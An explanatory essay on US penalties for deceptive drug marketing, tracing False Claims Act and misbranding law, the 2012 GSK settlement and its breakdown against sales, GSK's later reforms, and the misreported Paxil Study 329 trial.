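# Fines for deceptive drug marketing compared with the profits they are meant to deter

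## When drug marketing becomes fraud, and what a company can be made to pay

Pharmaceutical companies in the United States have paid billions of dollars to resolve government charges that they marketed medicines deceptively. Some allegedly told doctors that a drug worked for conditions in which trials had found no benefit. Others allegedly hid side effects or paid doctors to prescribe their drugs. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011) lists sixteen whistleblower cases about marketing for unapproved uses that companies settled between 2004 and 2010, for a total of $7.9 billion.

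The drugs also earned large sums. A company that profits from deception and pays for it years later may still come out ahead, depending on how much extra profit the deception brought in, how likely the authorities were to discover it, and how much they then collected. The same is true of any firm whose customers cannot easily check its safety claims, including AI developers.

### Approval, the label and misbranding

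No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to show in clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective for each intended use, and the label then lists the approved uses with doses and warnings. The FDA generally does not regulate how doctors then use the drug. They may prescribe it "off-label", for a different condition, age group or dose, and often have good reason to. Off-label uses made up about 21 per cent of prescriptions for 160 common drugs, according to figures that Randall Stafford reported in a medical journal and Judge Denny Chin cited in *United States v. Caronia* (2012).

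The FDA forbids off-label promotion, which is a company's marketing of a medicine for a use the agency has not approved. According to Kesselheim and colleagues, the ban exists because such marketing can spread uses that no good evidence supports, and because it weakens the company's reason to run the trials needed for approval.

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains no express ban on off-label promotion. The government instead treats it as misbranding, the offence of selling a drug whose labelling is false or misleading, or lacks "adequate directions for use". Adequate directions must cover every use the seller intends, and what its representatives tell doctors is evidence of that intent. If they promote an epilepsy drug for bipolar disorder, that becomes an intended use, and the drug is misbranded because its label has no directions for that use.

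The U.S. Code's *§ 331. Prohibited acts* bans introducing a misbranded drug into interstate commerce. Under *§ 333. Penalties*, a first violation is a misdemeanour that carries up to one year in prison and a $1,000 fine. It becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison and a $10,000 fine, if the offender acts "with the intent to defraud or mislead" or has a previous conviction. Fines of that size would hardly affect a large company, but general sentencing law allows far bigger ones.

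For a long time the FDA seldom used even these powers. According to *Punishing Pharmaceutical Companies for Unlawful Promotion of Approved Drugs* (Girard, 2009), the agency relied mostly on letters asking companies to correct their materials. Its advertising division referred no violations to the Justice Department between 2003 and 2007. Much of the money companies paid came through the False Claims Act, a general law against submitting false bills to the government.

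### From a sales visit to a false claim

That statute is the False Claims Act. It applies to anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment to the government or, in the words of the U.S. Code's *False claims* section, "causes to be presented" such a claim. The quoted phrase matters most here because a drug company rarely bills the government for a prescription. The example of an invented drug, Tarvenol, shows how the law connects the company to the bill.

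1. The FDA approves Tarvenol for seizures in adults.
2. The company tests it in bipolar disorder, and the trial fails.
3. A sales representative visits a psychiatrist and hands over an article that reports the trial as a success.
4. The psychiatrist believes the article and prescribes Tarvenol to a bipolar patient on Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes.
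5. The pharmacy fills the prescription and bills Medicaid $200. Nobody at the pharmacy has lied, and Medicaid pays.
6. Medicaid did not in fact cover that use. The bill was therefore a false claim, and the company, which knew the trial had failed, caused it.

The fifth and sixth steps depend on coverage rules. The Justice Department explained in a filing in the *Polansky* case that the programmes at issue there generally pay for "medically accepted indications". For Medicaid, these are uses that the FDA has approved or that certain drug reference works support. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, has its own coverage limits.

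A company that loses such a case owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The U.S. Code (2010) sets that penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation. If the Tarvenol campaign produced 10,000 prescriptions and cost the programmes $2 million, the company would owe $6 million in trebled losses and another $50 million to $100 million in per-claim penalties. When a drug is cheap and widely prescribed, the total depends far more on the number of claims than on their value.

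One weakness of the theory is that "off-label" doesn't always mean "not covered", since the programmes pay for some off-label uses. In a 2025 appeal brief quoted by Bexis (2025), the Justice Department itself argued that off-label marketing is "not, without more, sufficient" to make the later claims false. Medicare's test is whether the drug was reasonable and necessary for the particular patient. Bexis, who writes from the industry's side, concludes that such an individual test is an obstacle to assessing damages.

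The other is causation. The company's marketing leads to a bill only through a doctor's decision to prescribe, and if a psychiatrist would have prescribed Tarvenol anyway, the marketing did not cause the bill. Girard considers the government's theory of causation questionable in this kind of case. The theory is surely easier to accept where the company lied, because a doctor who relied on a false trial report did not judge the evidence independently.

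### Kickbacks

A company that describes its drug accurately can still cause false claims by paying kickbacks. A kickback is a payment or gift meant to induce a doctor or other party to prescribe or recommend a product that a government health programme pays for. Since 2010 the federal kickback statute has expressly treated a claim that results from a kickback as false, even if the drug was approved for the patient's condition and worked.

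The payments often look like fees for work. Kesselheim and colleagues read 41 whistleblower complaints about off-label marketing and found allegations of direct financial incentives to doctors in 35 of them. In 18, the whistleblowers described efforts to steer gifts towards doctors who already prescribed heavily off-label, and in 15 they described consulting roles or focus groups whose real purpose was to pay prescribers. These are accusations by people who stood to gain from any money recovered. The sample is also selective, since it includes only cases that the Justice Department thought strong enough to join.

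### Whistleblowers, and why cases settle

Deceptive marketing is hard to see from outside. Of the 37 complaints that described companies' internal practices, 25 mentioned efforts to conceal the off-label campaign, such as orders to remove all mention of it from internal reports. The government therefore depends on insiders, and the False Claims Act pays them to come forward. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31, §3730*, a private person may bring a whistleblower suit, also called a qui tam suit, on the government's behalf as well as their own.

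The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the suit succeeds, the whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The same release reports a record 1,297 new suits that year across all industries. In the drug cases that Kesselheim and colleagues studied, 71 per cent of the 55 whistleblowers were sales representatives.

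Once the department joins, the company nearly always pays, usually through a settlement. Girard attributes this largely to the threat of exclusion, a ban on federal health programmes paying for the company's products, which could cost more than any fine. Per-claim penalties add to the pressure. A settlement also lets a company avoid admitting most of what the government alleges. When GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) paid $3 billion in 2012, it pleaded guilty to three criminal counts, but the civil claims remained "allegations only", in the words of the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*.

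Girard complains that these bargains let the department avoid having judges test its legal theories. The one major exception so far supports this complaint. In 2012 two employees of Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company, sued over its promotion of two HIV drugs, Prezista and Intelence. Miller & Chevalier's *Janssen's Appeal of $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Verdict Raises Constitutional Questions* recounts that the government declined to join and the case went to a six-week trial in 2024. The jury rejected the kickback claims but found against the company on off-label promotion. The resulting $1.64 billion judgment is the largest in the Act's history, according to the appeal brief of Janssen Products (2025).

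Drew, Herbert and colleagues break the judgment down into $360 million of trebled damages and more than $1.2 billion of civil penalties. Seiden (2026), in *J&J Unit Targets $1.6 Billion False Claims Award*, puts the number of false claims at nearly 160,000. On those figures, the government lost about $750 per claim and the penalty was about $8,000 per claim, so the whole judgment is more than thirteen times the loss.

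It is uncertain whether Janssen will ever pay the judgment. In its brief, the Justice Department defended the size of the penalty but argued that the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury about when the programmes cover a drug, according to ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Files Brief in Johnson & Johnson's Appeal of $1.6 Billion FCA*. More than twenty years after the first large off-label settlement, a federal judge and the Justice Department still disagreed about what makes an off-label claim false. Janssen also argues that the Constitution does not allow private people to use the government's power to sue. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected one version of that argument in another case on 1 September 2026, but Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* lists other pending challenges, including one in the Third Circuit,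 where Janssen's appeal is. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) noted that as of January 2026, more than thirteen years after the suit began, the government had collected nothing from the judgment, although the official total for the year includes it.

### What each payment is for

The totals that newspapers report usually combine payments that serve different purposes. "Penalty" here means all the money a company must pay for a violation, which can have up to five parts.

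| Payment | What sets the amount | Who receives it | Punishes or returns money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | Sentencing law, after a guilty plea or conviction | Federal government, mostly a fund for crime victims | Punishes |
| Forfeiture | The property or proceeds obtained through the offence | Federal government | Takes back proceeds |
| Damages under the False Claims Act | Three times the government's loss | Federal programmes and the Treasury, less the whistleblower's share | One third matches the loss; the rest goes beyond it |
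| Civil penalty per claim | A sum within a statutory range for each false claim | Federal government, less the whistleblower's share | Punishes |
| Restitution | The victims' loss | The victims, who may be patients, insurers or health programmes | Returns money |

States have their own false claims laws and recover money for the part of Medicaid they fund, so a large settlement usually has a federal portion and a state portion.

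Even damages above the government's loss are not all punishment. If the government loses $100 and recovers $300, the whistleblower receives between $45 and $90 of the recovery, and the government has had to investigate and wait, often for years. Punishment is even harder to separate from compensation in a settlement. GSK agreed to pay $1.043 billion over off-label promotion and kickbacks, and the Justice Department announced the federal and state shares without saying how much of the total covered losses and how much was added on top of them.

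The False Claims Act also uses the wrong measure for deterrence, because it bases damages on the government's losses. Those damages exclude what private insurers and patients spent on the same drug because of the same deception, and the company keeps that revenue unless someone else sues for it or a criminal court takes it into account.

### Truthful promotion and free speech

In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York held that the government sometimes may not punish a company for what its representatives tell doctors. The case concerned Alfred Caronia, who sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for certain patients with narcolepsy. In October 2005 a doctor who was cooperating with investigators recorded Caronia recommending it for fibromyalgia and agreeing that it could treat chronic pain. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiracy to introduce a misbranded drug, a misdemeanour,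 and the judge imposed a year's probation, 100 hours of community service and a $25 assessment.

The appeals court threw out the conviction by two votes to one. Prosecutors said they had used Caronia's words only as evidence of Xyrem's intended use, but Chin, writing for the majority, found that they had prosecuted him for the words themselves. Under the First Amendment, the government may restrict truthful commercial speech about a lawful activity only if the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. Chin accepted that drug safety was such an interest. But he reasoned that because doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem off-label and academics could lawfully recommend it, silencing only the manufacturer did little for safety and kept information from the people making the decision. He said the government could instead have required disclaimers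 or capped off-label prescriptions.

Judge Debra Ann Livingston dissented, warning that the ruling threatened the foundations of drug regulation. The law has always treated sellers' words as evidence of what a product is for. Livingston pointed out that a hardware shop may sell turpentine but may not label it as a cure for every pain.

However, the majority wrote that the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading promotion, which left prosecutors considerable room to bring other cases. It also noted that the prosecutors had never argued that Caronia's statements were false. They might have tried, since on the recording he calls Xyrem "a very safe drug", and its label carried the FDA's most serious warning.

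The government has since relied on that opening, and on a second argument. The Justice Department's *US Statement of Interest in Cestra*, filed in a whistleblower suit against the drug maker Cephalon, argues that *Caronia* does not apply because the False Claims Act punishes a company for causing false bills, not for speaking. Jones Day's *Government Files Statement of Interest Distinguishing Caronia in Off-Label Promotion False Claims* (2013) reports that the government sees the central question as whether the company's marketing caused the claims. This is a litigant's position, and a critic could reply that a company that told doctors only the truth would still be penalized for its speech. The argument from falsity is much stronger, because the *Caronia* majority accepted it. *Caronia* does not protect a company that misreports a failed trial, as the government alleged GSK had done with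 its antidepressant Paxil.

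## The GSK settlement of 2012

On 5 July 2012, the British drug maker GSK pleaded guilty in a federal court in Boston to three crimes. Two concerned the promotion of its antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin, and the third concerned missing safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia. The company paid $1 billion in the criminal case and about $2 billion more to settle civil claims. The Justice Department called it the largest health care fraud settlement in US history. The judge, Rya Zobel, said she had trouble keeping track of the numbers, according to the Associated Press's *GlaxoSmithKline pleads guilty to health fraud* (2012).

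Critics soon compared the $3 billion with the roughly $28 billion that the three drugs had brought in. But part of the $3 billion had nothing to do with those drugs, or even with marketing, and most of the $28 billion probably came from lawful sales.

### Paxil

The FDA had approved Paxil only for adults. From April 1998 to August 2003, GSK promoted it for depression in patients under 18, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012). GSK's own trials had failed to show that the drug worked in that age group. The government alleged that the company helped prepare and distribute a journal article that reported one of those trials as a success, and that it did not make the data from two others available.

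New York State had sued GSK over the same conduct in 2004. The New York Attorney General's *Complaint* quotes a 1998 internal document whose stated aim was to manage the release of the trial results to "minimise any potential negative commercial impact". After the article came out, a product manager sent it to every representative selling Paxil, with a memo proclaiming "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescent depression. The memo also told representatives not to use the article with doctors. The attorney general considered that instruction boilerplate, since the sales force had no other use for such a paper, and noted that representatives apparently had Paxil targets for psychiatrists who treated only children and adolescents. When doctors wrote to GSK for information, its replies left out the trial in which placebo had done better than the drug.

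GSK also sponsored dinners, lunches and spa afternoons at which a paid speaker discussed Paxil for children and adolescents. It held larger gatherings, called Paxil Forum meetings, at expensive resorts, with golf, snorkelling, balloon rides and deep-sea fishing, according to MM&M's *GSK settlement reveals junkets*. GSK covered airfare and lodging and paid each attending doctor $750 and each speaker $2,500, according to Pharmafile's *GSK ruling another failing will industry learn*.

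In a poll of attendees, 12 per cent said they would now be more comfortable prescribing Paxil to children and adolescents. MM&M also reports GSK's own estimate that such events brought in $900,000 of additional revenue in 2000. If that estimate is right, the meetings alone account for a tiny share of Paxil's total sales.

### Wellbutrin

Between January 1999 and December 2003, Wellbutrin was approved only for major depressive disorder, but GSK promoted it for weight loss, sexual dysfunction, substance addictions and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, among other uses. *Exhibit Index Glaxo Whistleblower Case*, from Phillips & Cohen, the law firm that represented two of the whistleblowers, lists a June 2001 GSK memo headed "New Data on Weight" and a set of slides on the drug's effect on body weight.

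The government alleged that GSK promoted its drugs in several settings that looked like professional exchange. One was the sham advisory board, which pays doctors to sit through a company's promotion. A company may properly pay a few doctors for advice about a drug. Another setting was supposedly independent medical education, the courses doctors take to keep their knowledge up to date. MM&M reports that GSK paid one prominent speaker almost $1 million in 2003 alone for lectures and recordings of this kind.

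A press report posted by the University of Bordeaux says that a public relations firm working for GSK publicised an eight-week study of only 25 people, which led to headlines about a possible rival to Viagra. The report also describes a sales campaign called "Operation Hustle" that included trips to Jamaica and Bermuda, and says that GSK withdrew funding from a doctor who refused to remove safety concerns from an article.

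Pradko, whose speeches the government's complaint cites, said the complaint took them out of context and that the talks "weren't meant to sell drugs, ever", according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. GSK acknowledged only that on "some occasions" certain representatives, speakers and consultants had promoted Wellbutrin for unapproved uses in violation of federal law.

### Avandia

The criminal charge over Avandia was narrower than much of the commentary suggests. It concerned the annual reports that companies must send the FDA to help it judge whether a drug remains safe. Between 2001 and 2007, GSK left certain data out of these reports, including data from two studies it had begun because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. But the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged that GSK had given the FDA the data "in other forms". Omitting the data from the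 required reports was less serious than withholding them from the agency altogether, though it may well have made a pattern of risk harder to spot.

In its civil allegations about Avandia, the government said that GSK had told doctors the drug had a positive effect on cholesterol, without well-controlled studies to support the claim. It also said that GSK had sponsored programmes suggesting the drug benefited the heart, when the approved label warned of cardiovascular risks. The alleged deception concerned the drug's safety in its approved use, so it could have influenced any Avandia prescription.

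### What GSK admitted

GSK pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours, according to the law firm Debevoise's *GSK $3 Billion Settlement Reflects Continued Expansion in Scope of Pharma Plea*. The company admitted that Paxil's labelling was false and misleading about use in under-18s, that Wellbutrin's labelling lacked directions for the uses the company had promoted, and that it had failed to report the Avandia data. Because the charges were misdemeanours, prosecutors did not have to prove that GSK intended to defraud or mislead.

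The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* on off-label promotion and kickbacks records that GSK "expressly denies" the civil allegations except where its guilty plea admits them. GSK also told reporters that many of the agreement's allegations were "either inaccurate or incomplete" (Holland, *GlaxoSmithKline to pay $3 billion for health fraud*, 2012). No court tested the allegations, so the accounts of resort trips and sham boards come mostly from whistleblowers and prosecutors, although company documents support some of them.

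Andrew Witty, then GSK's chief executive, expressed regret and said the matters "originate in a different era for the company". That is true of Paxil and Wellbutrin, but not of the allegations about the asthma drug Advair, which extend to June 2010, two years after Witty took over in May 2008.

### Where the $3 billion went

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine, Paxil | $159,768,000 |
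| Criminal fine, Wellbutrin | $554,433,600 |
| Criminal fine, Avandia | $242,612,800 |
| Forfeiture, Paxil and Wellbutrin | $43,185,600 |
| Civil payment, off-label promotion and kickbacks for nine drugs | $1,042,612,800 |
| Civil payment, claims about Avandia's safety | about $657 million |
| Civil payment, price reporting | about $300 million |
| Total | about $3 billion |

The fines could far exceed the $1,000 set by the drug law because general sentencing law bases the amount on the money involved and a multiplier. That may help explain why the Wellbutrin fine was more than three times the Paxil fine, even though the Paxil case involved children and an allegedly false account of a trial.

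The last civil item concerns price reporting, not deceptive marketing. Drug makers must report their lowest price to the government and pay Medicaid rebates based on it. The government alleged that between 1994 and 2003 GSK and its predecessors sold some drugs in bundles at steep discounts, left those discounts out of the prices they reported, and so underpaid Medicaid. The rest of the settlement, about $2.7 billion, covered GSK's marketing and the Avandia reports.

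Much of the remainder concerned drugs that rarely made the headlines. In the U.S. Department of Justice's breakdown of the off-label payment by drug, Advair accounts for about $711 million, or 68 per cent. GSK had allegedly promoted Advair as a first treatment for mild asthma, a use the FDA had not approved. Wellbutrin accounts for $167.0 million, the epilepsy drug Lamictal for $54.7 million, Paxil for $52.6 million and the anti-nausea drug Zofran for $2.3 million. A further $54.6 million covers alleged kickbacks across all nine drugs, including cash, travel, meals, journal clubs and mentorships.

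### The comparison with sales

*Glaxo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion in Fraud Settlement*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Thai health-policy institute HITAP, gives sales of $11.6 billion for Paxil, $10.4 billion for Avandia and $5.9 billion for Wellbutrin "during the years covered by the settlement". The figures come from IMS Health, a company that collected data on drug sales. The $3 billion settlement was 10.8 per cent of the three drugs' combined sales of $27.9 billion.

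This ratio compares a payment for many drugs with the sales of three. A fairer ratio would include only the payments that the settlement documents assign to each of those three drugs.

| Drug | Sales in the years covered | Fine plus civil payment | Payment as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxil | $11.6 billion | $212 million | 1.8% |
| Wellbutrin | $5.9 billion | $721 million | 12.2% |
| Avandia | $10.4 billion | $900 million | 8.7% |
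| All three, with forfeiture | $27.9 billion | $1.88 billion | 6.7% |

Compared on the same basis, the penalties were a smaller share of sales than the critics' figures imply. That share is weak evidence of whether GSK profited from the violations, because the sales include those to every adult who took Paxil for an approved use. The relevant amount is the unlawful gain, meaning the extra profit from the violations, which nobody has published for these drugs.

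Figures from the New York Attorney General allow a rough estimate of the Paxil sales at issue. Prescriptions for minors with mood disorders brought GSK about $55 million in the United States in 2002. If sales ran at that rate for all 65 months of the unlawful promotion, they came to about $300 million, less than 3 per cent of Paxil's total sales. GSK's $212 million payment is about 70 per cent of that $300 million. But mood disorders accounted for fewer than half of the 2.1 million Paxil prescriptions written for minors in 2002. If the promotion also encouraged the rest, and they sold at the same average price, the sales at issue were nearer $700 million and the payment was about 30 per cent of them.

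The Paxil payment was between 2 and 70 per cent of sales, depending on which sales are counted. Even the narrowest count overstates GSK's gain, because some doctors would have prescribed Paxil to teenagers without encouragement and the pills cost money to make and sell. But GSK also had the use of the money for years. At 5 per cent interest, a dollar earned at the start of 2001 would have grown to about $1.75 by July 2012. On these figures the payment might have been larger or smaller than the gain, and the 1.8 per cent figure makes the comparison look much more certain than it is.

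The gain from Avandia's marketing cannot be estimated in the same way. Researchers can at least try to count off-label prescriptions, but a misleading claim about safety can affect every buyer. The gain then depends on how many buyers would have chosen another drug if they had known the truth.

### The critics, and the share price

In *GlaxoSmithKline Settlement Still Not Enough to Deter Illegal Behavior by Pharmaceutical Industry*, Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that such fines "pale in comparison to the profits generated from such activity", but he gave no estimate of those profits. GSK's record is better evidence for his argument. Public Citizen had counted $4.5 billion in fines and settlements that the company paid to federal and state governments between 1991 and November 2010, more than any other drug company. One of those cases, over drugs that did not meet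 their approved quality standards, included $600 million in civil payments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The repeated payments suggest that earlier ones had not deterred GSK enough, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because cases take so long. The oldest of the whistleblower suits behind the 2012 settlement dates from 2003, so much of the Paxil and Wellbutrin promotion was over before GSK paid many of the earlier penalties.

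The economist and former US labour secretary Robert Reich made a different objection in *Big Pharma's $3 billion slap on the wrist* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2012). He compared the $3 billion with $27.5 billion of sales and said it could almost count as a cost of doing business. He also argued that the settlement hurt the wrong people, because most shareholders in 2012 had bought their shares after the price already reflected the illegal profits, and prosecutors had charged no executives. Reich mistakenly calls Avandia an antidepressant and overlooks the guilty plea when he says that GSK had not officially admitted any wrongdoing. Neither error affects his argument about shareholders, which is stronger than the comparison with sales because it would apply to a fine of any size imposed a decade late.

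In *Acting Assistant Attorney General for the Civil Division Stuart F. Delery Speaks*, Delery complained that "for far too long" people had heard that the industry regarded settlements as the cost of doing business, a phrase critics also used. The Incidental Economist's *Pharma fraud* agreed that the industry saw settlements this way, and suggested recovering more of its gains.

GSK could afford to pay. It had sales of $44 billion and a net profit of nearly $9 billion in 2011, according to Common Dreams (2012), so the settlement cost about a third of one year's profit. GSK had announced the $3 billion figure in November 2011 and said that its existing legal provisions covered it, according to KFF Health News' *Glaxo Pays $3 Billion To Settle U.S. Investigations*. When the final settlement was announced eight months later, GSK's shares rose 1.6 per cent in New York, to $46.30, as Modern Healthcare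 (2012) reported. Investors already knew the figure, so the rise shows only that the final terms contained no bad surprise.

### What GSK promised

Prosecutors told the court that the settlement was in the government's interest because it was "about real change" at GSK. Instead of probation, the company accepted duties under its plea agreement and under a five-year corporate integrity agreement with the health department's inspector general. In return for these duties and the settlement money, the inspector general gave up the discretionary power to exclude GSK's products from federal health programmes over the same conduct.

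GSK's most important duty was to stop rewarding sales representatives for sales and instead assess them on their knowledge of the products and their dealings with doctors. The Justice Department described pay based on territorial sales goals as "one of the driving forces" behind the misconduct. The company would also seek to recover up to three years of bonuses and incentive pay from senior executives if they, or people they supervised, engaged in significant misconduct. It would publish all its human studies, including those with unfavourable results, and keep commercial staff from deciding which studies to run or when to publish them. Its board and the president of its US business would certify compliance every year.

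Delery said that under the plea agreement GSK would owe $20,000 for each day that a report or certification was late or one of the policies lapsed. A policy that lapsed for a whole year would cost $7.3 million, less than a third of GSK's average daily net profit in 2011. The possibility of exclusion was surely a stronger reason to comply. Debevoise, writing for corporate clients, was more troubled by a term requiring GSK to report on its compliance directly to prosecutors.

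Some of these changes were already in place. Witty had stopped tying the US sales force's bonuses to sales targets in 2011, according to BloombergQuint's *Glaxo changes how it pays sales reps as drugmaker bets on cancer*. The settlement made it harder for GSK to reverse that reform while the agreement lasted.

### Bribery in China

In June 2013, a year after the guilty plea, Chinese police began investigating GSK's subsidiary there for bribery. In September 2014 a court in Changsha fined the subsidiary 3 billion yuan (£297 million) for bribing "non-government personnel". GSK (2014) announced the fine, accepted the verdict and apologised to Chinese patients, doctors and hospitals.

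The fine was a record for a company in China and equalled 39 per cent of GSK's 2012 sales of drugs and vaccines in the country, according to BioCentury's *GlaxoSmithKline pharmaceuticals news* (2014). This percentage is not directly comparable with the American ones, which cover several years of sales. The Chinese court also treated individuals differently, convicting five senior managers, including the head of the Chinese business, and giving them suspended prison sentences, according to Davis Polk's *GlaxoSmithKline Found Guilty of Bribery and Hit with Record Fines in China* (2014).

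GSK had evidently not extended its American reforms to its Chinese business. It separated pay from sales targets there only after the investigation began. In December 2013 it announced that it would scrap individual sales targets across the group and stop paying doctors to speak for its products, as Kirka reported in *GSK to scrap individual sales targets* (2013).

### Which changes lasted

The corporate integrity agreement ended on 31 December 2017, and GSK began to undo its reforms within a year. In October 2018 it said it would again pay doctors to promote its medicines and to attend medical meetings. In May 2019 it announced that, from July, individual sales targets would again determine the variable part of pay for representatives selling specialty medicines, including cancer drugs, in the United States, Britain and Canada.

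GSK only partly returned to variable pay. It capped the amount, and representatives could receive it only if they met standards for training and ethical conduct. Those who promoted drugs off-label would lose at least the bonus and possibly their jobs, according to Pharma's Almanac's *GSK Announces Changes to Their Sales Representative Incentive Program*. Reuters' *GSK to change incentives for sales representatives* (2019) called it "a cautious return". But GSK had still restored a form of the incentive that the Justice Department blamed for much of the misconduct.

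After the agreement ended, GSK kept the power to recover executives' pay in its pay policy for directors and widened the circumstances that could trigger it (GSK, 2020). It is harder to check whether GSK has kept its promise to publish every trial, because outsiders can look only for studies they know exist. The journal that published the Paxil article added an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, only after more than 20 years of criticism, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'*.

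GSK said it changed sales pay to attract and keep good staff. Sheri Mullen, a senior GSK executive, said in Fierce Pharma's *GSK may be reviving incentive pay for sales reps* that GSK had expected its rivals to copy its earlier reform. None did, and their continued practice of paying reps for sales left GSK at a disadvantage in hiring.

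## Harm to patients, and how it is measured

We cannot tell from GSK's guilty plea how many people the company hurt. "Harm" in these cases can mean injuries from the drug, injuries from the deception, or money wasted on a drug that did not help, and the amounts can be very different.

Suppose doctors prescribe Tarvenol, the invented epilepsy drug, to 1,000 bipolar patients at $200 each. It does nothing for their illness and injures 20 of them. Suppose also that doctors who knew about the failed trial would still have prescribed it to 300 of these patients. The deception then accounts for 700 prescriptions and, if everyone faces the same risk, 14 injuries. If those 700 patients would otherwise have taken a drug that injures 5 people in every 1,000, the deception caused only 10 or 11 additional injuries. Payers spent $200,000 for no benefit, $140,000 of it because of the deception, and nearly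 all of that money went on patients the drug did not injure.

A randomised trial can measure the injuries a drug causes. Injuries caused by deceptive marketing are much harder to estimate, because no trial shows what doctors would have done had they known the truth. Damages under the False Claims Act are based on the money the government wasted on the drug, so a company can owe far more over an expensive but harmless drug than over a cheap one that kills people.

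Deceptive marketing occasionally leaves a record. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (Prictor, 2022) describes how Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, paid $1 million in kickbacks to Practice Fusion, which supplied doctors with software for patient records. In return, the software showed doctors an alert that listed opioids as an option for pain alongside treatments with better evidence. The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019 and produced tens of thousands of extra prescriptions for long-acting opioids, fewer than one for every 2,000 alerts. Even with this record, nobody knows how many of those patients became addicted or died.

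### Study 329

The best-documented case of a misreported drug trial is Study 329, which tested Paxil (paroxetine) in adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, began the trial in 1994. Investigators at 12 centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 people aged 12 to 18 who had been depressed for at least eight weeks. They randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to the older antidepressant imipramine and 87 to placebo. Neither patients nor investigators knew who was taking what. The trial excluded anyone with a definite suicide plan or a suicide attempt during the current episode.

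The protocol, written before the trial began, set two main measures of success at eight weeks. One was the average fall in the Hamilton score, a standard rating of depression. The other was the share of patients who "responded", meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The company planned the trial to detect a difference of 4 points on the Hamilton scale, described in the protocol as large enough to matter to patients.

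Keller, Ryan and colleagues (2001), in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective". Their table shows that paroxetine failed on both main measures. About 67 per cent of the paroxetine group responded, against 55 per cent on placebo, a gap that chance could easily explain in a trial this small (p = 0.11). The difference in Hamilton scores was not statistically significant either (p = 0.13).

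The favourable conclusion rested on four other results. One was that 63 per cent of patients on paroxetine ended with a score of 8 or below, compared with 46 per cent on placebo. In the text, Keller and colleagues called this result "response (i.e., primary outcome measure)", although it used only half of the protocol's definition. A reader who checked the table against the methods section could have caught the switch, but a busy doctor reading the abstract was unlikely to. Keller's university announced the result under the headline *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (Brown University, 2001).

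Fourteen years later, an independent team reanalysed the trial from the company's own records. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) followed the original protocol and found no significant benefit on any measure the protocol specified. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The team found no significant errors in the data on the main measures. The two papers disagree about benefit because the 2001 paper gave most weight to four measures that were not in the protocol. The company said it had added them in an analysis plan about two months before it learned which treatment each patient had received. The team repeatedly asked for evidence of this and received none.

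On suicidal behaviour, the two papers also disagree about what happened to the patients.

| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The 2001 article listed most of these events as "emotional lability", a term few readers would take to mean a suicide attempt. It also reported that 11 patients on paroxetine and 2 on placebo had serious adverse effects, but that the treating investigators had attributed only one of the 11 cases, a headache, to the drug.

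The higher count also has weaknesses. The reanalysts could read the 77,000 pages of patient records only through a slow remote connection, so they examined 93 of the 275 files, mostly those of patients who had dropped out. At least 1,000 pages were missing. They name three cases that another team might classify differently, though removing all three from the paroxetine total would still leave 8 against 2. They ran no significance tests on harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret them. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that one of them, David Healy, had testified against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid another, Jon Jureidini, to analyse GSK documents for a class action. GSK maintained that the 2001 article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors.

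Other trials support the finding on benefit more firmly than the finding on suicide. *An international, multicenter, placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine in adolescents* also found no benefit on its two main measures. Suicidal events occurred in 4.4 per cent of patients on paroxetine and 2.1 per cent on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents* cites a pooled analysis of 5,260 young patients in which fluoxetine (Prozac) worked better than placebo, but paroxetine did not clearly do so. The FDA put its strongest warning on antidepressants for young people in 2004. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, accept that concerns about children are legitimate but argue that the evidence shows no increase in completed suicides among the young. The warning and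 this argument could both be right, since suicidal thoughts and attempts are far more common than deaths.

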